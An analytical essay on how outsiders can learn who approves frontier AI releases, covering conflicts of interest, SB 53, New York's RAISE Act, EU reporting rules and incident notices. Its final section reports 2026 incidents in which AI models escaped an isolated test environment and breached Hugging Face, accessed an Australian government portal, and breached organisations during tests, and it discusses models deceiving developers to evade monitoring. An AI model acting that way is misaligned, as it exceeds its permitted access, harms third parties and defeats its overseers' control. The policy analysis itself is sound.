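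Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a company to publish the financial holdings of the people who approve its releases. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a policy that explains how the company identifies and manages catastrophic risks, including risks from internal deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Developers that sign the EU Code give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

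An outsider has to combine two kinds of document. A safety framework can show which officer approves a release, and a prospectus can show how many shares that officer holds. If the company hasn't listed its shares, the outsider may have only the framework.

Securities law also sets tighter deadlines. Once a company is listed, its directors and senior executives must report most trades in its shares within two business days. If an Anthropic founder sells shares on a Monday, the public will know by Wednesday, but the founder could approve a risky internal deployment on the same Monday without having to tell the public that week.

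The SEC does not check whether a prospectus is true, and Anthropic had to say so on the cover of its own. Readers have some protection because investors can sue over false or misleading statements that matter to the value of the shares. But the rules exist to protect investors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warns investors that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. Someone worried about a dangerous release has a different concern, since the founders and the other shareholders might all profit from the release.

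### From a test result to a release

At OpenAI, the approval path starts with the Safety Advisory Group. *Transparency in AI Lab Governance* (Nallagundla, 2025) quotes the company's description of it as "an internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders". Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this group examines the test results and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, oversees these decisions.

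That committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business and appoints its directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Under these commitments, the committee can require further safeguards or stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, did not sit on the board of the business, but most of the Foundation's other directors did. Both the committee's power to stop a release and the overlap between the two boards are on the public record.

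Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework, decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. If they decide to release the model, they must tell the board and the Trust first, but they do not need either body's approval. Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026, so version 2.2 shows how the company set up the process but may not match every current step.

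The Trust has no veto over releases on this path. To stop one against the chief executive's wishes, it would have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace enough of them to change the board's decision. This could take weeks, whereas the chief executive can approve a release in an afternoon. OpenAI's committee has a more direct power, but can only use it if someone tells the committee about the release early enough.

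| Step | What outsiders can find out | Where the public record usually stops |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | Its role, and some of its conclusions from system cards | The full recommendation and any dissent |
| OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it | That it has the power to do so | Who decided, and for what reasons |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision | Its members and its power to stop a release | What it was told, when, and how it responded |
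| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Their formal roles and their shareholdings | Their discussion of a particular model |
| Anthropic's board and Trust hear of the decision | Their members and powers | Whether anyone objected, and what happened then |

OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in how firmly they commit to getting outside opinions. Nallagundla finds that OpenAI's wording leaves more to its discretion, since the Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to consult independent experts. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its main procedures, but that review may come many months after a release.

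Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would approve its response when a model reached a warning threshold. It named three internal councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so a reader can't tell which council has to agree or what happens if they disagree. Shareholder filings from its parent company, Alphabet, show that Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, but not who approves a Gemini model.

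### Scoring the written rules

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, compared the frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published the quotations and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

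The median governance score was 20%, but a company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each governance criterion would score 75%. This gap was wider than in any other part of the study. One explanation the researchers offer is that AI companies could copy governance practices from other industries but still have to invent some of the methods for measuring AI risk.

Few of the frameworks describe anyone independent enough to challenge a decision. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail, and the median was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and don't specify who makes the final decision or can veto it.

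These scores measure what companies have written down, as the researchers acknowledge. A company would score poorly if it had a strict procedure but hadn't published it, and would score well if it had a well-written procedure but ignored it. Anthropic's 75%, for example, measures how fully the company described the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024 Anthropic gave that post to Jared Kaplan, one of its seven founders, whose remaining shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. That stake matters when judging his independence, but a score for the written description cannot reflect it.

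Scores also go out of date when companies revise their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless companies list and explain their changes.

### Whether disclosing a conflict makes advice better

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the common assumption that disclosing a conflict of interest reduces the harm it does. Volunteers saw jars of coins briefly from a distance and guessed how much money each held. Advisers examined the jars up close and suggested a figure. The researchers paid the guessers for accuracy. They paid some advisers more when the guesses were accurate and others more when the guesses were high. When advisers gained from high guesses, the researchers told only some of the guessers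 about that incentive.

Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $20 when the conflict was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed to the guessers. The guessers discounted the advice more when they knew of the conflict, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess was about $17 when the conflict was secret and about $18 when it was disclosed.

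Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have disclosed a conflict of interest, and may also exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say. Either could happen at an AI company. For example, an executive whose shareholding is public might feel entitled to describe a model's safety more favourably, on the grounds that readers know about the shares and can judge for themselves.

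The experiment is weak evidence about how large this effect would be for AI companies, though. The advisers dealt with strangers over small sums and had no reputation to protect. AI companies deal with the same regulators and journalists for years, and investors can sue them over false statements.

Later experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on what people can do about the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and their advice was less biased as a result. Disclosure may therefore work better on an executive who can still decline a grant of shares than on a founder who has held them for years. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt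 more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing might look like an accusation. They felt less pressure when they could decide in private.

### Removing the conflict, and power outside the chart

A company can remove a conflict of interest instead of disclosing it, either by having the person sell their shares or by giving the decision to someone who owns none. Anthropic removed this conflict for the trustees by requiring them to be financially disinterested, but not for the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the release decision. Outside evaluators can also have conflicts, for example when the company they assess is their client.

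There are reasons to leave some conflicts in place. The people who understand a model best are often those who built it, and companies usually pay them partly in shares. Owning shares can also make an executive more careful, because a disaster could make the shares worthless. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while an accident with a powerful model could do far more harm to the rest of the world. Share value is therefore a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable, even for an executive who thinks only of the long term.

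A complete chart of formal powers can also mislead. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its clear authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The organisation chart would have led an outsider to expect the dismissal to stand. Knowing how many employees were about to sell shares, and how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing capacity, would have improved that prediction.

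Outsiders can learn more about actual practice from records of past decisions than from any organization chart. OpenAI could publish how often its leadership rejected a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group in the past year, and Anthropic could publish how often a director or trustee objected to a release. Publishing either number would not help an attacker or a competitor. A count of zero could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody felt able to object, so readers would also need to see some of the recommendations.

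## What periodic reports contain and who receives them

Figures like these could appear in documents that AI companies already publish. The main ones are system cards, safety frameworks and recurring risk reports. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to produce much of this material on a schedule, though some of it goes only to regulators.

### Three kinds of document

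Developers usually publish a model's system card at launch, but some test results come out sooner. Before its Mythos model went on sale, Anthropic released detailed benchmark scores and reported a large jump in the model's hacking ability, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

Readers need the company's safety framework to interpret a system card, because the framework sets out which test results call for stronger safeguards. Suppose the framework in the invented case barred internal use of any model that tampered with its logs in more than 1% of test tasks. Three deletions in 200 tasks is 1.5%, so a reader would need both documents to see that the company had broken its own rule.

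In February 2026, Anthropic added risk reports to its framework and committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's models at once. Anthropic had already written a narrower report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that earlier report using internal Anthropic documents and the company's answers to its questions.

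Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular standalone report to a system card for describing internal deployment. In a card, a developer can explain how internal models helped build the model it is launching, but may leave out uses unrelated to a launch, such as everyday research or testing other models. A standalone report would also continue if the developer stopped publishing cards.

### From a test result to a published report

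Suppose the company in the invented case has to report on its internal use of models every quarter. Its staff first gather test results, monitoring logs and incident records. They can report only what somebody recorded, and they rarely publish enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies published many evaluations of their leading models but gave limited detail about their methods. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that met the questions during training may score highly without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

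Drafters have to stop collecting information at some point. New York's Department of Financial Services wants summaries of internal-use risks within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so a summary covering the executive's decision of 3 March would be due by 30 April, 58 days later. A decision made on 1 January could take 119 days to reach the regulator. For a system card, the deadline is the model's launch, and by then employees may have used the model for weeks. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

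The American state laws let the company choose who writes and approves the report. Charnock and colleagues also decline to assign the job to lawyers, technical staff or a dedicated team, because developers differ so much in structure. National Law Review advises companies to make someone responsible for each commitment in their framework and to keep evidence of how test results influenced decisions. The chief executive of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its quarterly accounts, but neither California nor New York requires a named executive to sign a safety report. In the invented case, the executive who overruled the safety team could also approve how the report describes that decision.

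The company then removes what it doesn't want to publish. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a plain-text copy of the state's law, allows redactions to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information, and keep the full version for five years. New York has the same rule.

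These safeguards apply only to text that someone wrote and then removed. Both laws require large developers to provide summaries of their risk assessments, and the drafters could leave the safety team's objection out of a summary without redacting anything. They would then not have to explain the omission to the reader.

### What three sets of rules require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

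Both laws cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They place the heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers publish only basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. An analysis from the California Legislature calls this "a higher level summary".

In the European Union, the AI Act binds every developer that sells a general-purpose model there. Developers of the most capable models can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

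| Scheduled duty | Trigger or frequency | Who receives it | Governance content | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: safety framework | Review at least yearly; publish major changes within 30 days | Public | Internal practices for carrying out the framework; review of safeguards before release or extensive internal use | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: transparency report | By the release of a new or substantially changed model | Public | Steps taken to follow the framework; role of outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
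| SB 53: internal-use risk summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | None specified | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE: framework and transparency report | As in California | Public | As in California, but the framework must go into detail | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| RAISE: internal-use risk summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the state agrees to | New York's Department of Financial Services, in confidence | None specified | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
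| RAISE: disclosure statement | Every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or other reported facts change | New York's Department of Financial Services, which publishes a list of filers | Major owners | $1,000 a day |
| EU AI Act: technical documentation | Before release, with updates | EU AI Office, on request | None specified | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
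| EU Code: safety framework | Assess at least yearly | EU AI Office; public summary where needed | Who is responsible for managing the most serious risks | Same, if the developer breaches the Act |
| EU Code: model report | By release; at least every six months for the most capable models | EU AI Office; public summary where needed | Why the developer considers the risk acceptable; use of the model in building or overseeing others | Same, if the developer breaches the Act |

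The table leaves out deadlines for reporting incidents, which are counted from the incident rather than set by calendar date. Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027 and adds independent audits.

The two American laws differ in who controls the timetable. A developer in California can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling the state in writing, while in New York the regulator has to agree to the change. The New York regulator can also write new reporting rules without the legislature, and the bill text on the New York State Senate website suggests possible additions, such as requiring companies to send in their frameworks.

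Both states' laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so using a model internally doesn't trigger a public transparency report. The company in the invented case wouldn't have to publish one for the model it started using on 3 March. If it were a large developer, its published framework would have to describe how it reviews safeguards before extensive internal use, but it wouldn't have to publish the results.

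New York's disclosure statement will give outsiders a little more information about ownership. OpenAI, which has not listed its shares, will have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company or did in the previous five years. A listed company has to name only owners of 50% or more. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes but no claim on profits, so it is unclear whether it counts as an ownership interest of that size. New York must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details, but it is unclear from the bill whether the list will include the owners.

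The penalties differ far more than the duties. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in either state. The American fines alone would hardly deter a company of that size, though a lawsuit by a state attorney general could also damage its reputation and reveal internal records.

New York is building some capacity to use the filings it receives. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its filing portal on 10 November. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the regulator review companies' frameworks and will test advanced systems independently.

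### Reports that only the regulator sees

The quarterly summaries are the only scheduled reports under either state's law that specifically cover internal use, and the public can't read them. Both states exempt them from public-records requests. California must also limit access to officials with a specific need to know. The legislature's stated reason is that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

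Confidentiality may persuade a company to put more in writing. But it also prevents independent researchers from checking the summaries for mistakes or comparing them across companies, which leaves the checking to the state. SB 53 requires officials to review incident reports, but neither it nor the New York bill requires them to review the quarterly summaries. Both laws ask for a summary of "any assessment", so it is unclear what a company must send if it made no assessment that quarter.

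The states differ in what they let officials share. SB 53 expressly allows California to share incident reports and employees' warnings with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but the provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. New York's regulator may share the summaries with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already have.

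The public will receive limited information. California must publish anonymous, combined information about incidents every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. New York can add anything else it considers relevant to frontier model safety, which might include general findings from the quarterly summaries.

### What developers could disclose about internal use

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies in much detail what developers should report about internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues try to supply that detail. They focus on models that do "privileged tasks", which shape the company's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, producing training data and testing other models. Their definition includes models that the company also sells, because these can do sensitive work inside the company too.

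| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models compare with public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; their share of internal computing | Outsiders can follow the pace of progress inside the company | Competitors learn about its plans and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how many changes to training code an expert reviews | Outsiders can estimate how much damage an accident might do | Competitors learn the company's methods, and the company may attract unwelcome attention |
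| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models; how it tests the monitoring; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Outsiders gain some assurance that the safeguards are adequate | Attackers, or a misaligned model, may learn how to avoid detection |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; rules for staff; how the company reviews its practices | Outsiders can judge whether the company is able to catch and handle problems | The company may avoid examining itself closely, or use a competitor's weaker rules as an excuse |

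To address these risks, they mainly propose publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. For example, the public might learn that a company monitors its coding agents, while an evaluator learns exactly how the monitor works. A company could also tell regulators about a new family of models straight away and the public a little later.

This approach deals with most of the security risk but, as the researchers admit, does less about embarrassment, because a regulator may still find the company's practices inadequate. Managers who expect to have to disclose whatever an internal review finds may decide not to hold it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings confidential, which might make companies more willing to cooperate but would leave the public knowing less.

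For developers that can't answer everything, the researchers pick out four subjects that they think offer the most benefit for the least burden:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards it has in place
- what share of changes to its training system a human expert reviews, and how

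The last of these would give outsiders a number to track from one report to the next. A fall from 90% to 40% in a year would show that the company was relying much more on models to check or simply make changes to the systems that produce the next models.

The list contains little about authority, and the full proposal has no question about who approved an internal deployment, whether anyone objected or what the decision-maker stood to gain. The company in the invented case could truthfully answer that it watches for deleted logs and that its leadership reviews any it finds. It would then have complied without revealing that one executive with a large shareholding had overruled the safety team in an afternoon. A regulator that adopted the list could fix this by asking how many internal deployments went ahead despite a written objection.

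Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the developer's internal use changes significantly. They leave the definition of "significant" to later work, but mention a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that would tie updates to the developer's safety case, its structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer would have to update its report when something undermined that argument. If little had changed, it could file a short report confirming the old one. Charnock and colleagues would still require it to report new privileged uses, even if it believed the existing safety case covered them.

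### Scoring what companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies on 100 indicators, and a company earns a point for each one on which it discloses enough information. Thirty-four of the 2025 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power. The rest cover the model itself and how people use it after release. For each way of acquiring training data, such as licensing it, a separate indicator covers the five main sources.

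For the 2025 edition, the third, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers themselves gathered the information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, with help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could respond before the scores became final. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this and states that the scores were final before he started and that a colleague reviewed his work.

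The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, Mistral's fell by 37 points and OpenAI's by 14. Google's fell by only 6 points and Anthropic's by 5.

The lower average is not strictly comparable with the earlier one. Wan and colleagues substantially revised the indicators in 2025, adding questions about how companies acquire data and monitor use. They also scored a different group of companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A company could therefore lose points without withholding anything it had previously disclosed. Still, some companies did become less open. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

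The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into the exercise. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, and the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a very high one.

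A company can score well without being safe or making true statements. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework in the study by Stelling and colleagues but finished in the index's middle group. The study assessed companies' plans for managing severe risks, while the index also gives credit for disclosing details such as energy use. Someone worried about internal deployment would learn more from the index's individual indicators than from its total score.

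### The case for reporting at intervals

Researchers can make these comparisons because companies publish documents that stay the same long enough to study. California and New York make comparison easier by requiring every large developer's framework to cover the same ten subjects, including cybersecurity, outside assessment and internal use. Readers can then see where one company is vague and others are specific. Test results are harder to compare because each company chooses many of its own tests.

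A regular schedule is also easier to enforce. If a summary is due on 30 April and hasn't arrived by 1 May, the regulator knows something is wrong. If the company must report only after a "significant change", the regulator depends on the company to notice the change and admit it was significant. Charnock and colleagues point out that frequent changes could lead companies to rush their reports or file them improperly. A quarterly deadline gives staff time to investigate an odd test result, repeat the test and correct errors before anyone relies on the figures.

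A published report gives outsiders a fixed statement they can hold the company to. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Large developers can also face fines for breaking their own frameworks. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the written record could later be used against them. That may be too optimistic, since exposing a false statement requires other evidence, and a company may expect that none will come to light.

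The threat of fines also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to pausing development when a model fails a test can be fined for continuing, while one that says it "may consider" a pause has committed to very little. Companies can also change their promises, as long as they publish major changes and the reasons for them within 30 days.

Periodic reports also limit how many secrets leave the company. Staff can check a 20-page summary line by line for details that would help a thief or a competitor, but they can't do this for everything an outsider might see during months of access to internal systems. If someone later disputes what the company removed from a published report, the attorney general can seek the original in court, provided the company has kept it for the required five years.

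## What outsiders miss between reports, and how far incident notices and employees fill the gap

Scheduled reports always describe a company as it was some time ago. How much a reader misses depends on how often the company reports, how long it takes to publish and how fast things change in between.

### How old a reader's information is

Let T be the time between reports, and let L be the publication delay, measured from the last day a report covers to the day readers receive it. Suppose T is three months and L is one month. A company's report on January to March comes out on 30 April, when its newest information is one month old. The next report comes out on 30 July, so on 29 July readers still have nothing later than 31 March, and their newest information is four months old.

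The age of the information therefore starts at L and rises steadily to L + T just before the next report, so its average is the midpoint, L + T/2. In the example, that is two and a half months.

A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(age/D) while information about it ages. In METR's earlier measurements, the length of task that the best models can complete, counted in the time a person would need, doubled about every four months. At that rate, with a one-month delay and quarterly reports, task length has grown by a factor of 1.5 when the information is at its average age and 2 when it is at its oldest. With annual reports, those factors are 3.4 and 9.5.

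METR published new measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, citing The Information. This table shows how much the choice of D matters. The last column is only an illustration of slower progress.

| Reports | Age of information (average, worst) | Growth if D = 3.6 | Growth if D = 4 | Growth if D = 12 |
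|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | 2.5 months, 4 months | 1.6 times, 2.2 times | 1.5 times, 2 times | 1.2 times, 1.3 times |
| Every 12 months | 7 months, 13 months | 3.8 times, 12.2 times | 3.4 times, 9.5 times | 1.5 times, 2.1 times |

The first figure in each growth column is the growth at the average age of the information. The average growth over the interval is higher (4.0 instead of 3.4 for annual reports with D = 4) because the quantity grows by more each month as the information gets older.

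With annual reports, removing the one-month publication delay would cut the average age of the latest reported information only from 7 months to 6. Switching to quarterly reports with the same delay would cut it to 2.5 months. The delay matters more for quarterly reports because it accounts for 40% of that average age.

D is the time it takes for the length of tasks models can finish to double, and risk may not grow at the same rate. A model that can finish tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and better safeguards could make it safer than its predecessor. Risk can also jump in a day, for instance when a company first lets a model change the company's servers.

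There is also disagreement about how well METR's tasks represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He points to OpenAI's data on its own research work, in which the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. METR's update includes some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A larger D is more appropriate for that kind of work.

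*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is based on evidence from public models, but companies may already be using stronger ones.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that reports are published at fixed intervals. But a company publishes a system card when it launches a model, so it chooses T. If a test produces a worrying result, the company can postpone the launch, which may be the safest decision but also delays the report.

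California and New York do not require a public report when a developer cancels a launch, even when outsiders would particularly want to know the reason. For example, Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests.

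Leaving out unreleased models can also distort a trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving was higher than the figure in Anthropic's latest system card because METR included models not yet launched.

Developers usually run their final tests on the version they intend to sell. An earlier version may have behaved worse, and an accident during training might not affect the finished model's scores. A system card can therefore accurately describe the finished model and still omit the most important thing that happened during its development.

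Facts about authority don't involve a quantity that can double, so only the age of the information matters. Suppose a company reports annually with a one-month delay, and changes who approves releases the day after a reporting period ends. Readers will have the wrong name for 13 months, until the report on the following period comes out.

### Whether more frequent reports would help

The formula suggests that companies should report more often. Researchers were able to test a similar idea on financial accounts because American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reporting at different times between 1950 and 1970.

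*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) found that companies that started reporting more often cut their investment substantially compared with companies that did not. The researchers think the best explanation is that managers who must show results every quarter focus on the short term, since an investment lowers this quarter's profit and may not pay off for years. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), a survey of about 400 executives, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

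Other studies found benefits or no harm. *Financial Reporting Frequency, Information Asymmetry, and the Cost of Equity* (Fu, Kraft and Zhang, 2012) found that, in roughly the same period, American companies that reported more often had a smaller gap between what insiders and outside investors knew, and could raise money more cheaply. Britain required quarterly reports from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017) found no significant effect on investment from either change. Many British companies had described their quarter in words rather than detailed figures, which may have put less pressure on their managers.

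*The Effect of Reporting Frequency on the Timeliness of Earnings* (Butler, Kraft and Weiss, 2007) found that share prices reflected earnings sooner at companies that chose to move from half-yearly to quarterly reports. It found no such improvement at companies that moved because the regulator made them. A company that doesn't want to inform people can put very little in an extra report.

The evidence on short-termism applies only partly to AI safety reports. Quarterly accounts put pressure on managers because shareholders react to them, but the quarterly summaries that AI companies send to California are confidential, so shareholders cannot react to those. The risk would be greater if companies published a number every quarter, such as the share of training-code changes that experts had reviewed. Managers could raise that share by making each review quicker. They might also put off a six-month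 study of why a model deletes its logs, since it would produce nothing for the next report.

More frequent reporting therefore suits facts that a company already records, such as which models its staff are using and who approved them, better than it suits long investigations. Even monthly reports with a one-month delay would be too slow for an attack that takes three days, because readers would have information up to two months old.

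### When the law requires an incident notice

Event-driven disclosure avoids the wait for the next report, but only if an event meets the legal definition of an incident. SB 53, the California law, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", as set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
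- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must have one of a few causes, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. The fourth kind of incident, which involves deception, excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke that deception, as METR's *Frontier AI regulations* also notes.

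| Rule | What triggers a notice | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A critical safety incident | 15 days after the developer discovers it | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | A critical safety incident, with a similar definition | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | Department of Financial Services |
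| Both state laws | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after the developer discovers this | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
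| EU Code of Practice | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

When a reporting deadline starts running matters as much as how long it is. New York's 72 hours start when a developer decides that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal decision. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the shorter deadline a marked departure from California's law. The periods in the EU Code run from the day a developer learns that its model was involved. None of these periods starts while the developer is unaware of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may have fewer incidents to report.

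The first notice can be brief. California asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was being used internally. The developer may file an amended report later. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the state has to review only developers' reports. In New York, developers may be able to report under an equivalent federal rule instead. If they do, they must send the state copies at the same time, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry.

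Neither state publishes the notices themselves. An incident that California reviewed on 2 January 2027 might not appear in the state's yearly summary for twelve months, and the summary would not name the company. The laws alert officials to incidents but leave the public largely dependent on what companies choose to announce.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require less harm than SB 53 does before an event counts as an incident. Under SB 53, only deception can qualify without any harm. According to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, an article on the forum LessWrong, three of the bill's four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, deception that subverts controls, and loss of control.

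### Three incidents in 2026

In July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In June, an OpenAI agent had gained access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests.

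| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew or gave notice | When the public learned of it | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July; detailed reports followed on 26 August | 46 days from the start of the attack to the detailed reports |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the government by 10 September | By 24 September | 84 days to the notice |
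| Anthropic's security tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | At least 91 days for the earliest breach |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report and press coverage, and the Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Hugging Face noticed and announced the attack on it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI took "way too long to inform the Government" (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

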